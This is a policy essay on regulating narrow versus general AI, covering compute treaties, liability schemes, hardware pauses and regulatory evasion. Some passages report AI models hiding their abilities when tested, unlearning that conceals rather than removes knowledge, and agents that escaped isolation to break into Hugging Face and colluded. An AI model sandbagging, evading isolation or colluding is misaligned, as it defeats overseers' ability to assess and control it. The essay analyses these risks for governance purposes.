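| Hacking model for vetted defenders | Caught if the developer deliberately improved its hacking; otherwise depends on recklessness | Unclear: may deceive people or modify itself | Caught: whether limited access counts as being on the market is unclear | Caught: passes the cost and revenue tests |

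## Whether the line can be checked and kept

Suppose a treaty treats narrow systems more leniently than general ones, and a company declares its new model narrow. Before relying on that declaration, an inspector would have to establish:

- that the model is narrow now
- that it will stay narrow when people train it further or connect it to other systems
- that nobody is training a forbidden system somewhere else

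The model and its training records can provide evidence that it is narrow, but governments can learn what other people are training only by tracking the world's AI chips.

### A treaty that counts compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty in fifteen articles. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

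The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would never have to test for this ability, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Code and data disclosed beforehand; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
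| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The treaty's compute ceiling is low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues are cautious because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and because developers keep learning to build more capable systems with the same amount.

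To enforce the ceiling, governments would have 120 days to find every connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which looks feasible because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them.

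On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so exempting smaller groups of chips spares hobbyists without making forbidden training practical. But smaller groups are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips are easy to find and 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups below 100 to be quite difficult. A hidden group of 160 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in about ten weeks, so the treaty would be weakest against groups that are small but still large enough for forbidden training.

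Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared facilities were doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Owners could keep running existing models. With 2025 methods, chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. Slowing the connections between chips would therefore prevent large-scale training but let a data centre keep serving a chatbot. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

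A country that suspected cheating elsewhere could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But every member of the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree, and at first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, which might affect whether a state thought it could get away with cheating.

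### What the treaty does about kinds of AI

The draft also restricts research into methods that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. It permits and encourages research for particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work.

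This part of the treaty requires classifying research, and some cases would be difficult. A chemist who finds a better way to select training data for a drug-discovery model may have found a method that also improves chatbots. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide such cases.

Under the treaty, existing general models could stay in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling, and developers had published the weights of many. Since nobody can recall published weights, the treaty limits only further training of these models.

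Scher and colleagues could accept this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence research by themselves. That assumption looks weaker now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a model that OpenAI had already trained, so a limit on new training would have come too late to stop them. The draft's commentary had already warned that controlling how people use dangerous models would require more invasive checks, and that each year of delay makes monitoring harder.

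The technical body could exempt specialised AI by authorising larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Either council member could veto an exemption. The table applies the rules to some of the earlier examples.

| Example | Training compute | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About 2 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
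| Radiology company's extra training | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | No approval needed |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
| Genome model | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without an exemption |
| New leading general model | Above 10²⁵ | Prohibited |

The ceiling would stop the genome model and allow a small general chatbot, which is nearly the reverse of the policy in the slogan. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can calculate the training compute in advance, and the chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity. A model's narrowness leaves no such physical trace. From outside, a data centre training a weather model may look much like one training a chatbot.

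The treaty therefore uses compute to decide which systems to forbid, and the kind of system to decide which to exempt. Because the kinds are vaguely defined, this seems better than asking officials to classify every AI system in the world. Only developers of large specialised models would need an exemption, and wanting one gives them good reason to open their data and code to inspection.

### How long a fixed ceiling lasts

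A ceiling on compute loses force as training methods improve. Suppose reaching some dangerous ability takes an amount of compute C today, and the ceiling is a tenth of that. If better methods divide the compute needed by r each year, then after t years a developer needs C / rᵗ. The tenfold margin is gone when

C / rᵗ = C / 10, which gives t = ln 10 / ln r

Estimates of r vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A halving time of eight months makes r about 3.

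Most benchmarks are useful only briefly, because early models all fail them and later models all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that their main method gives an r of 6, with 95% intervals running from 2 to 50 across model families.

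The highest of these figures comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least compute. A weighted average of the lines gives 60× per year, but the weights were subjective, and the median line gives 16×. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

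| r | Source | Stated uncertainty | How long a tenfold margin lasts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.8 to 5.3 | 2.1 years | 1.4 to 3.9 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years | 0.6 to 3.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 to 50 | 1 year | 0.6 to 3.3 years |
| 60 | MIRI's weighted average | 2 to 200, for its forecast of 20 | 0.56 years | 0.4 to 3.3 years |

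*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also lists three estimates that support the lower figures. All three put r at about 3 or 4, and one is from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Epoch AI notes that the available studies do not fully capture improvements made after the main training run, where developers have recently put much of their effort. I would not plan on a tenfold margin lasting more than about two years.

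The estimates also measure somewhat different things. MIRI's figure of 60 measures how fast developers learn to reproduce an ability that some model already has. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI points out that distillation cuts the compute needed but does not take the small model beyond what existing models can do. The higher figures are therefore relevant if existing models are already dangerous, but a lower r is probably the better guide if the danger begins at a level that no model has reached.

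Progress may also be less smooth than in the formula. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs and finds that the gains grow with scale. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch to the transformer design accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. If these findings are right, a ceiling could itself slow progress, because new methods would never reach the scale at which they help most, but one discovery could also use up most of the margin at once. The experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result at the treaty's ceiling requires extrapolating very far.

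The technical body could respond by lowering the ceiling. If r is 3, the ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about four years, and the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. Eventually the treaty would have to cover ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. Their proposal restricts research to avoid reaching that point, so the treaty's long-run success depends more on those restrictions than on the exact ceiling.

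### A pause built into the hardware

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin accepts that limits on hardware are temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. He would support giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, but only if he became convinced that legal liability was not enough.

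In his more advanced version, a secure chip in industrial AI hardware would let the hardware run only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military affiliation. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. Any one body could start a "soft pause" by withholding its signature. Consumer hardware would be unaffected.

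Inspectors would have a much easier job than under MIRI's treaty, since they would only need to check randomly chosen machines for the chip and wouldn't have to find out what anyone was computing. But the pause would not distinguish narrow AI from general AI, so it would stop a hospital's tumour detector along with a general agent if both ran on industrial hardware.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much time the pause would gain. If the largest training runs shrank in proportion, a 90% cut would create a tenfold margin. At an r of 60, better methods would use up that margin in under seven months. The margin from a 99% cut would last a little over a year at that rate, and about four years at an r of 3. These estimates are probably too short, because researchers who had lost most of their computers would find improvements more slowly.

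The hardware is also not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take two to five years if they had to resist a competent state, and owners would then need new or modified chips. A government that wanted to be able to pause in 2030 would have to start well before anyone knew whether a pause was necessary.

### Many narrow services

Limits on training do not control what people build by combining finished models. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that AI could reach general ability this way, even if no single system is general. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task and together can do almost anything people want, including develop new services.

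A drug company might have separate services that search the literature, propose molecules, predict toxicity, plan syntheses, order chemicals, run a laboratory robot and analyse the results. Each could pass a test for narrowness. If the company adds a service that chooses the next experiment and a short program that passes results between the services, it has a system that can run a research programme by itself, although none of the original services has changed.

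Drexler thought building separate AI services would be safer than building one general agent. Each service has a limited task, time and resources, and finishes when it delivers the result, so it has little use for lasting power. People can put the same question to several independently developed services and compare the answers. Separate systems with different training would also be less able to collude against their users. He expected AI to improve through a development process that people could inspect, rather than inside one system that rewrites itself.

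Critics doubt that the services would stay separate. Gwern's economic argument applies here too, since a company can save money by using software instead of people to pass work between services. The connected system may then behave like an agent that pursues whatever goal the company set. Some work may also be hard to divide. In running a business, for example, decisions about hiring, prices and products depend on each other.

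Developments since 2019 have partly contradicted Drexler. Developers achieved breadth by training single large models on almost everything, and those models then overtook specialised ones in areas such as competition mathematics. His point about separation has held up better. In the July breach, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate worked together. They were general agents, so this is weak evidence about narrow services, but it suggests that developers need to enforce separation rather than assume it.

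Drexler's approach seems safer than a single unrestricted agent as long as people control the connections between services. An inspector would therefore have to examine which services can call which others, who sets the overall goal, and where a person must approve an action. Testing each service alone would not reveal this, and neither would MIRI's training thresholds, since connecting finished models requires no training.

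### Keeping a model narrow

An inspector also has to worry about changes inside a model. Developers have several ways to keep a dangerous ability out of a model or remove it afterwards, but how well the result survives further training varies greatly by method.

Filtering removes material about a subject before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the text they had filtered out as related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models substantially resisted as much as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, outperforming safeguards added after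 training by more than a factor of ten.

This is some of the best evidence that a developer can remove an ability in a lasting way. But the resistance has been shown only up to the amount of training the researchers tried. By the earlier formula, training on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/1,800 of the compute used in the model's original training. That is also about 1/800 of the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval, so chip monitoring could not be relied on to detect such a change.

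Another weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Removing knowledge from a model may therefore leave the general reasoning needed to apply it. Filtering is better suited to abilities that depend on specialised facts than to abilities such as planning, which a model can learn from almost any text.

Unlearning adjusts a finished model's weights to remove something it knows. It takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but the knowledge often seems to remain in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. For information learned in the original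 training, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

A more promising approach is to make one model unlearn the unwanted abilities, then train a fresh model on its output. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the new model learned the wanted abilities without most of the unwanted ones. In tests on small language and arithmetic tasks, a version of this method was almost as robust as perfect filtering, with 60 to 80% of the compute. It may not work as well on a leading model.

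The simplest way to keep a model narrow is to train it narrowly from the start. The radiology company's rival trained a small model only on radiology reports, so the model has no chemistry or programming ability to suppress. Someone could still train it to write programs, but they would gain little over starting from scratch. The drawback is that a report-writing model trained on 50,000 reports might mishandle an unusual phrase that a general model would understand.

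### What can count as evidence of narrowness

Testing a model's abilities is the obvious way to check a claim that it is narrow, but a model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly or used a poor scaffold. It might also have learned to perform badly when tested.

Inspectors can make the test stronger by training the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities and then tried to recover them. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore a hidden ability completely. If a model still fails after inspectors train it on good demonstrations, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability than a refusal or a wrong answer in a chat window. It is still not proof, because a method that recovers abilities researchers hid on purpose may not recover every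 other kind.

An inspector can use training records to work out the limits of what a model could have learned, provided the inspector can see the data, the code and the amount of compute, and can rerun parts of the training to confirm them. A model trained only on radiology reports cannot contain much about network security. If a model was derived from a general one, the inspector also needs the original model's records. A seller's description and a restricted interface are the weakest evidence, since neither limits what the weights can do.

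Inspectors could combine these methods by measuring how much of a head start the model gives someone who wants the forbidden ability. They would train the supposedly narrow model until it acquired that ability, do the same with an untrained model of the same size, and compare the compute each one needed. Suppose the untrained model needs 10²¹ FLOP. If the narrow model needs 9 × 10²⁰, it gives almost no head start. If it needs 10¹⁷, it probably had the ability already or was very close to it. For abilities as dangerous as designing a pathogen, inspectors would have to use a harmless substitute, such as the proxy questions O'Brien and colleagues used.

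A certificate of narrowness should state which abilities the inspectors looked for, how hard they tried to draw them out, and which version of the weights they examined. It should also list the tools and other models that the system may use. It would lapse when the developer retrained the model or added a connection, since either could give the system untested abilities.

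## What the split would do to developers' incentives

Developers have reason to pay for a certificate of narrowness only if the law treats narrow systems better than general ones. A software company, for example, might be choosing between building a general agent that runs a client's whole office and a program that only checks invoices for fraud. Governments can favor the narrow program in four ways.

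- **Prohibition** limits what the company may train. It can deter even a company with no money to lose, especially if individuals face prison, as under the Sanders and Casar bill.
- **Liability** lowers the expected profit from a dangerous product. The company might build the fraud checker instead, or sell an agent that asks before it pays anyone.
- **Approval costs** are the money and time a developer spends getting permission. If agents that ask first get a quicker review, these costs mainly affect how much autonomy the company sells.
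- **Public money** for protective work makes the fraud checker more attractive to train. It also gives the company a reason to describe its office agent as a fraud-prevention system.

Describing the product differently is a possible response to all four, and it is usually the cheapest.

### Aguirre's liability scheme

Tort law, which lets people sue over harm, already applies to software unless a statute says otherwise, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out. In the United States, the victim usually has to prove the company was at fault. Aguirre thinks fault is too hard to prove with advanced AI, because nobody fully understands how the systems work and several companies may have contributed to the harm.

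Market pressure does not make developers protect third parties. Customers who are harmed can switch to a competitor, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that third parties have no such leverage. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's hacking exercises and no way to demand that OpenAI isolate them better.

Aguirre would classify building and running a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, as American law already does with transporting explosives. Liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full sum from any responsible company, leaving the companies to divide the bill. Those who create or host the model would be liable, but its end users would not. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence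 or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order dangerous work to stop.

A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any of five safe harbours:

- The system is small, with training and running compute at least ten times below Aguirre's proposed caps. That means at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for running.
- It is weak, roughly meaning below human expert level at its intended tasks.
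- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that the developer specifically designed and trained it for.
- It is passive, with very little ability to act or do complex multistep tasks without direct human control, even after modest modification.
- The developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

The office agent would probably be subject to strict liability. A version that needed a person's approval for each step might qualify as passive, but only if customers could not easily remove that requirement. The fraud checker is narrow and passive, so it lacks two of the three properties, and Aguirre expects such systems to qualify more easily for a safe harbour. For most safe harbours, a developer would need a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. For the compute harbour, credible estimates would be enough.

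The safe harbour for weak systems needs better wording. A company could have its model qualify as weak by declaring that it is intended for writing prize-winning novels, at which it is mediocre, even if it is also expert at hacking. Testing the model on everything it does well would close this loophole.

*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* argues that the case for strict liability often relies on faulty analogies and will struggle politically. It recommends that researchers work instead on turning good safety ideas into legal duties. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) defends one such analogy, comparing an agent that escapes its developer's control to chemicals that leak into a river. The comparison seems fair for an escape like the July breach. It is much less apt when an office agent fills in a tax return wrongly, because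 courts already handle such mistakes under ordinary negligence law.

Aguirre does not expect liability to be enough. Lawsuits take years, and a company could treat the resulting fines as a minor expense, so he wants licensing to follow. Complying with the licensing rules could then become a safe harbour.

### Buterin's users, deployers and device owners

Buterin begins with users, whom Aguirre leaves out. He thinks holding them liable fits the incentives best, because they decide what AI does. According to Bitcoinist, he wrote that user liability creates "a strong pressure to do AI in what I consider the right way", meaning AI that extends a person's thinking and keeps responding to that person's intentions.

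Suppose a marketing firm tells an agent to find new customers, and the agent breaks into a rival's database. If the firm had to pay for the harm, it would look for an agent that asks before it connects to anyone else's computers, and developers would have a reason to sell one. Under Aguirre's scheme the developer and the host would pay instead, so they would have to anticipate what thousands of customers might ask for.

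Holding users liable may not work if they are poor or anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, but he accepts that someone with resources needs a reason to take precautions. He therefore also considers liability for deployers, who provide AI services to users, and for developers. He worries that developer liability could discourage open models, though he expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway.

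The two schemes differ little when one organisation builds the model, runs the agents and sets the task. OpenAI did all three in the July breach, so it would have been liable under either scheme.

Buterin also suggests making the owner of any device liable if an AI hijacks it while causing a catastrophe. This would give every hospital and power company a reason to secure its computers. But it could also punish victims, such as a hospital that was slow to install patches and might owe damages because an agent used its server to attack someone else. The rule would be fairer if it applied only to owners who had ignored a warning and could have afforded the repair.

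### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The office agent earns the company $100 million a year, and the fraud checker earns $40 million. Each year the agent has a probability p of causing $10 billion of harm, while the fraud checker causes none. If the company must pay for all the harm, the fraud checker is the better product when, in millions of dollars,

100 − 10,000p < 40, which gives p > 0.6%

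Now suppose the company has only $500 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the condition becomes

100 − 500p < 40, which gives p > 12%

| Yearly probability of disaster | Expected harm | Agent's expected profit, full liability | Agent's expected profit, company has $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $30 million | $70 million | $98.5 million |
| 5% | $500 million | −$400 million | $75 million |
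| 15% | $1,500 million | −$1,400 million | $25 million |

At 5%, the company would still choose the agent over the fraud checker's $40 million, even though the agent's expected harm is five times its earnings.

Liability can also change how autonomous a product the company sells. Suppose an agent that asks before every payment earns $70 million and cuts the probability of disaster from 5% to 0.2%. With full liability, its expected profit is $50 million, the highest of the three products. If the company has only $500 million to pay damages, the cautious agent's expected profit is $69 million, which is less than the unrestricted agent's $75 million.

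Full liability can also make the company give up a product that does more good than harm. If clients gain another $50 million a year from the unrestricted agent beyond what they pay for it, the agent is a better choice than the fraud checker until the probability reaches 1.1%, but under full liability the company would give it up at 0.6%. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) worries about this kind of error. Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* complains that the debate gives more weight to the danger of too much immunity than to the danger of too much legal risk.

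### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a party has too little reason to take care, and may take up dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full. Strict liability does not solve this, because it makes cases easier to win but leaves the defendant just as unable to pay. Joint and several liability helps more. If the agent ran on a rich cloud company's computers, victims could collect from that company, which would have good reason to check what its customers were running.

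Another remedy is compulsory insurance. If the company in the example had to buy $2 billion of cover and still risked its own $500 million, the fraud checker would become the better product at a 2.4% risk of loss instead of 12%, provided the insurer priced the risk correctly. The insurer could also refuse cover until the company added approval for payments.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought a claim of that size could bankrupt many AI start-ups but not Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. He recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer owned by the major developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research.

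Some evidence suggests that insurance can make an industry safer. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after owners had to rely on private insurance instead of a state clean-up fund. But those insurers had information about many thousands of tanks, such as their age and design, while insurers have hardly any data on AI catastrophes. Trout also notes that insurers in other fields have sometimes underpriced risk to win customers.

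Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. The simple model counts only a company's present assets, but its owners also care about future profits. If bankruptcy would cost the owners in the example another $1 billion in future business, the probability at which they switched would fall from 12% to 4%. The race for market share has the opposite effect. Trout doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against an accident. This seems right if they expect the winner to take most of an enormous market.

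Liability is weakest against a permanent loss of human control, the disaster that supporters of separate rules fear most, because nobody could collect damages afterward. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce that risk, but a government that considers the risk serious would need a prohibition or an approval requirement as well.

### Complying without becoming safer

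A company can escape a rule without making its product any safer by relabelling the product, staying just below a threshold, dividing the business or moving abroad. Three American state laws show how well current wording guards against this: California's SB 53 (the 2025 transparency act described earlier), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three put their heaviest duties on large developers of the most advanced models and set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year.

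**Relabelling.** SB 53 applies to a "foundation model", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a model that is trained on broad data, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and "designed for generality of output". The last condition has the same weakness as the use test, because a developer could describe a coding agent as designed only for programming, though a court might not believe it.

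**Staying under a threshold.** California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could use 9.9 × 10²⁵ instead, and its model would probably be almost as capable. Staying under the revenue line would make less sense, because the developer would have to turn away millions of dollars in sales to avoid publishing a safety framework.

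Distillation is a more useful way to stay under the compute line. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses its output to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁴. The Californian text is unclear about whether the large model's training counts toward the small one's total. Under Aguirre's method it would, giving the small model a total of 2.05 × 10²⁶.

There seems to be no evidence yet of AI developers bunching below a legal threshold, which is unsurprising because the laws are new and few companies train models this large. Bunching is well documented elsewhere. In France, many labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that the number of firms drops sharply at that size. The pressure to bunch depends on the consequences of crossing the threshold. It should be slight under the state laws but could be strong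 under Aguirre's scheme, where a developer could lose the safe harbour and face strict liability for a model just over 10²⁶ FLOP.

**Dividing the business.** The company in the example could transfer the agent to a separate firm with assets of $50 million. That firm could lose at most $50 million, less than the extra $60 million the agent earns, so it would keep selling the agent even if disaster were certain. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

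SB 53 partly guards against this by combining the revenue of companies under common control. But it would not combine a laboratory's revenue with that of an independent firm that sells the laboratory's model. It also counts only the previous calendar year's revenue, so a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would escape the heaviest duties while training its first model.

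Leaving a state would not free a developer from its AI law if the developer still wants customers there. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That approach works for rules about products, but a developer could more easily escape a rule about training by training a model in another country and using it only internally.

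Even a developer that breaks these laws faces modest consequences. Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York acts also expressly bar private lawsuits under them, so they add little to the pressure from liability.

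### What agents earn and what protection gets

Any rule has to compete with the revenue from general models. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion in September 2026 (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Trout's figure for Anthropic in mid-2025 was about $2 billion. These totals include chatbots and other products as well as agents, but such growth gives developers little reason to hold back and supports Gwern's argument that agents will out-earn tools.

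Nobody seems to publish a total for spending on protective AI, and the known grants are tiny by comparison. LawZero started with about $30 million, an amount OpenAI would take in within four hours at the reported rate. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First began a defensive technology programme in 2024 that gave the incubator an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

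The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many protective products pay for themselves. Companies buy malware filters to protect their own computers, and OpenAI earns money from models reserved for vetted defenders. The shortage is worst where the benefits go mostly to people who don't pay, as with early detection of outbreaks or repairs to free software. Buterin adds that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, since a company that publishes its vaccine design for anyone to use has trouble charging for it. Public money would do the most good in these areas.

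The split would also encourage developers to relabel products as defensive unless governments paid for results. DARPA's contest did this by scoring teams on the flaws they found and patched, so calling a system "defensive" earned nothing. Paying for results is harder with vaccines or air filters, because the benefit may be an epidemic that never happens. For such cases Buterin proposes "deep funding", in which jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend those answers to a network of projects. The organisers give most weight to the models that agree best with the jurors. This might spread money more fairly than a popularity contest, although applicants would presumably learn to write descriptions that score well with the winning models.

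### Whether the split protects the largest companies

Critics say such rules entrench the leading companies. Approval costs are largely fixed, so a $5 million review would take 1% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales, but half the revenue of one with $10 million. If only a few firms could afford approval for general agents, they would have that market to themselves. Large companies can also influence the details of the rules. According to the Daily Herald, amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about what auditors would examine and how they would protect company secrets.

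A similar dispute surrounds the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would require audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue and block state regulation of model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that two union leaders called it a "giveaway" to a handful of trillion-dollar companies. But NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that its "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The unions mainly objected to the loss of state laws, so their complaint is not good evidence that audits themselves favour large companies.

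Supporters of separate rules reply that most small companies would face fewer burdens than their largest rivals. A ten-person firm that trains a fraud checker would need no licence, and under Aguirre's scheme it could claim a safe harbour with an estimate of its compute. Aguirre is baffled that venture capitalists would want artificial general intelligence, because its owners would "eat all of the startups as a snack". California's legislature also chose to spare smaller companies, but it admitted that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks.

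Both sides may be right, because separate rules would probably make it harder to enter the market for powerful general agents and easier to compete in narrow products. A small company that builds on somebody else's general model, like the maker of the radiology program, would avoid most of the direct costs, but it would have fewer suppliers to choose from, and they could raise their prices. A government could reduce that problem by paying for small developers' safety reviews, so that new suppliers could afford to show that they meet the same standard as large companies.

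## What the split would do to states' incentives

A government can impose separate rules for narrow and general AI on its own developers, but not on a rival's. If the United States gave up autonomous general agents and China kept building them, or the reverse, the country that stopped might later have to accept whatever terms the other offered. Officials may therefore still want to build these agents even if they find every argument for restraint convincing.

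### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states that want only to keep what they have can end up in an arms race. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Germany had reason to worry about that navy whatever Britain intended.

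Jervis thought two conditions make the dilemma much milder. Defence may have the advantage, meaning that a state can hold territory more easily than an attacker can take it. Or defensive arms may differ visibly from offensive ones, which lets a state protect itself without alarming its neighbours. If the difference is visible, peaceful states can also recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to acquire offensive arms. Combining the two conditions produces four cases:

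| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | States still alarm each other, but all can be fairly secure |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Peaceful states need not alarm each other, but aggression may succeed | Doubly stable |

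Diplomats between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman, thought a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that there were clear cases on both sides even if nobody could draw a fine line between them. Anti-aircraft missiles can make an attack possible even though they seem purely defensive, since they have to wait for enemy planes. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield.

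Jervis's clearest examples of defense are things that cannot move, such as forts and fixed guns. A malware filter is similarly limited because it can only score attachments. A general agent is more like a mobile army, which can attack as well as defend.

### Which case AI is in

Leading general agents are probably in the doubly dangerous case. A foreign observer cannot tell a model that repairs one country's power grid from a model that will attack another's, since the weights may be identical. Attackers also seem to have the advantage in software as long as hospitals and utilities patch slowly. Malware filters and outbreak detection systems are much closer to the doubly stable case.

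If states gave up autonomous general AI and kept narrow defensive AI, they would be relying on systems that rivals could recognise as defensive. This would reassure rivals only if inspectors could confirm that the permitted models were narrow. The split alone would not give defence the advantage. Faster patching and vaccine production would help, and governments can pay for both without a treaty.

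Beliefs matter as much as technology. Jervis thought the European powers could have been in the doubly stable case before 1914, because France and Germany could both have built very strong defences. But their leaders believed attack had a big advantage, so they raced to arm and then to mobilise. Leaders who believe the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world may race in the same way, even if they are wrong.

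### A game between two states

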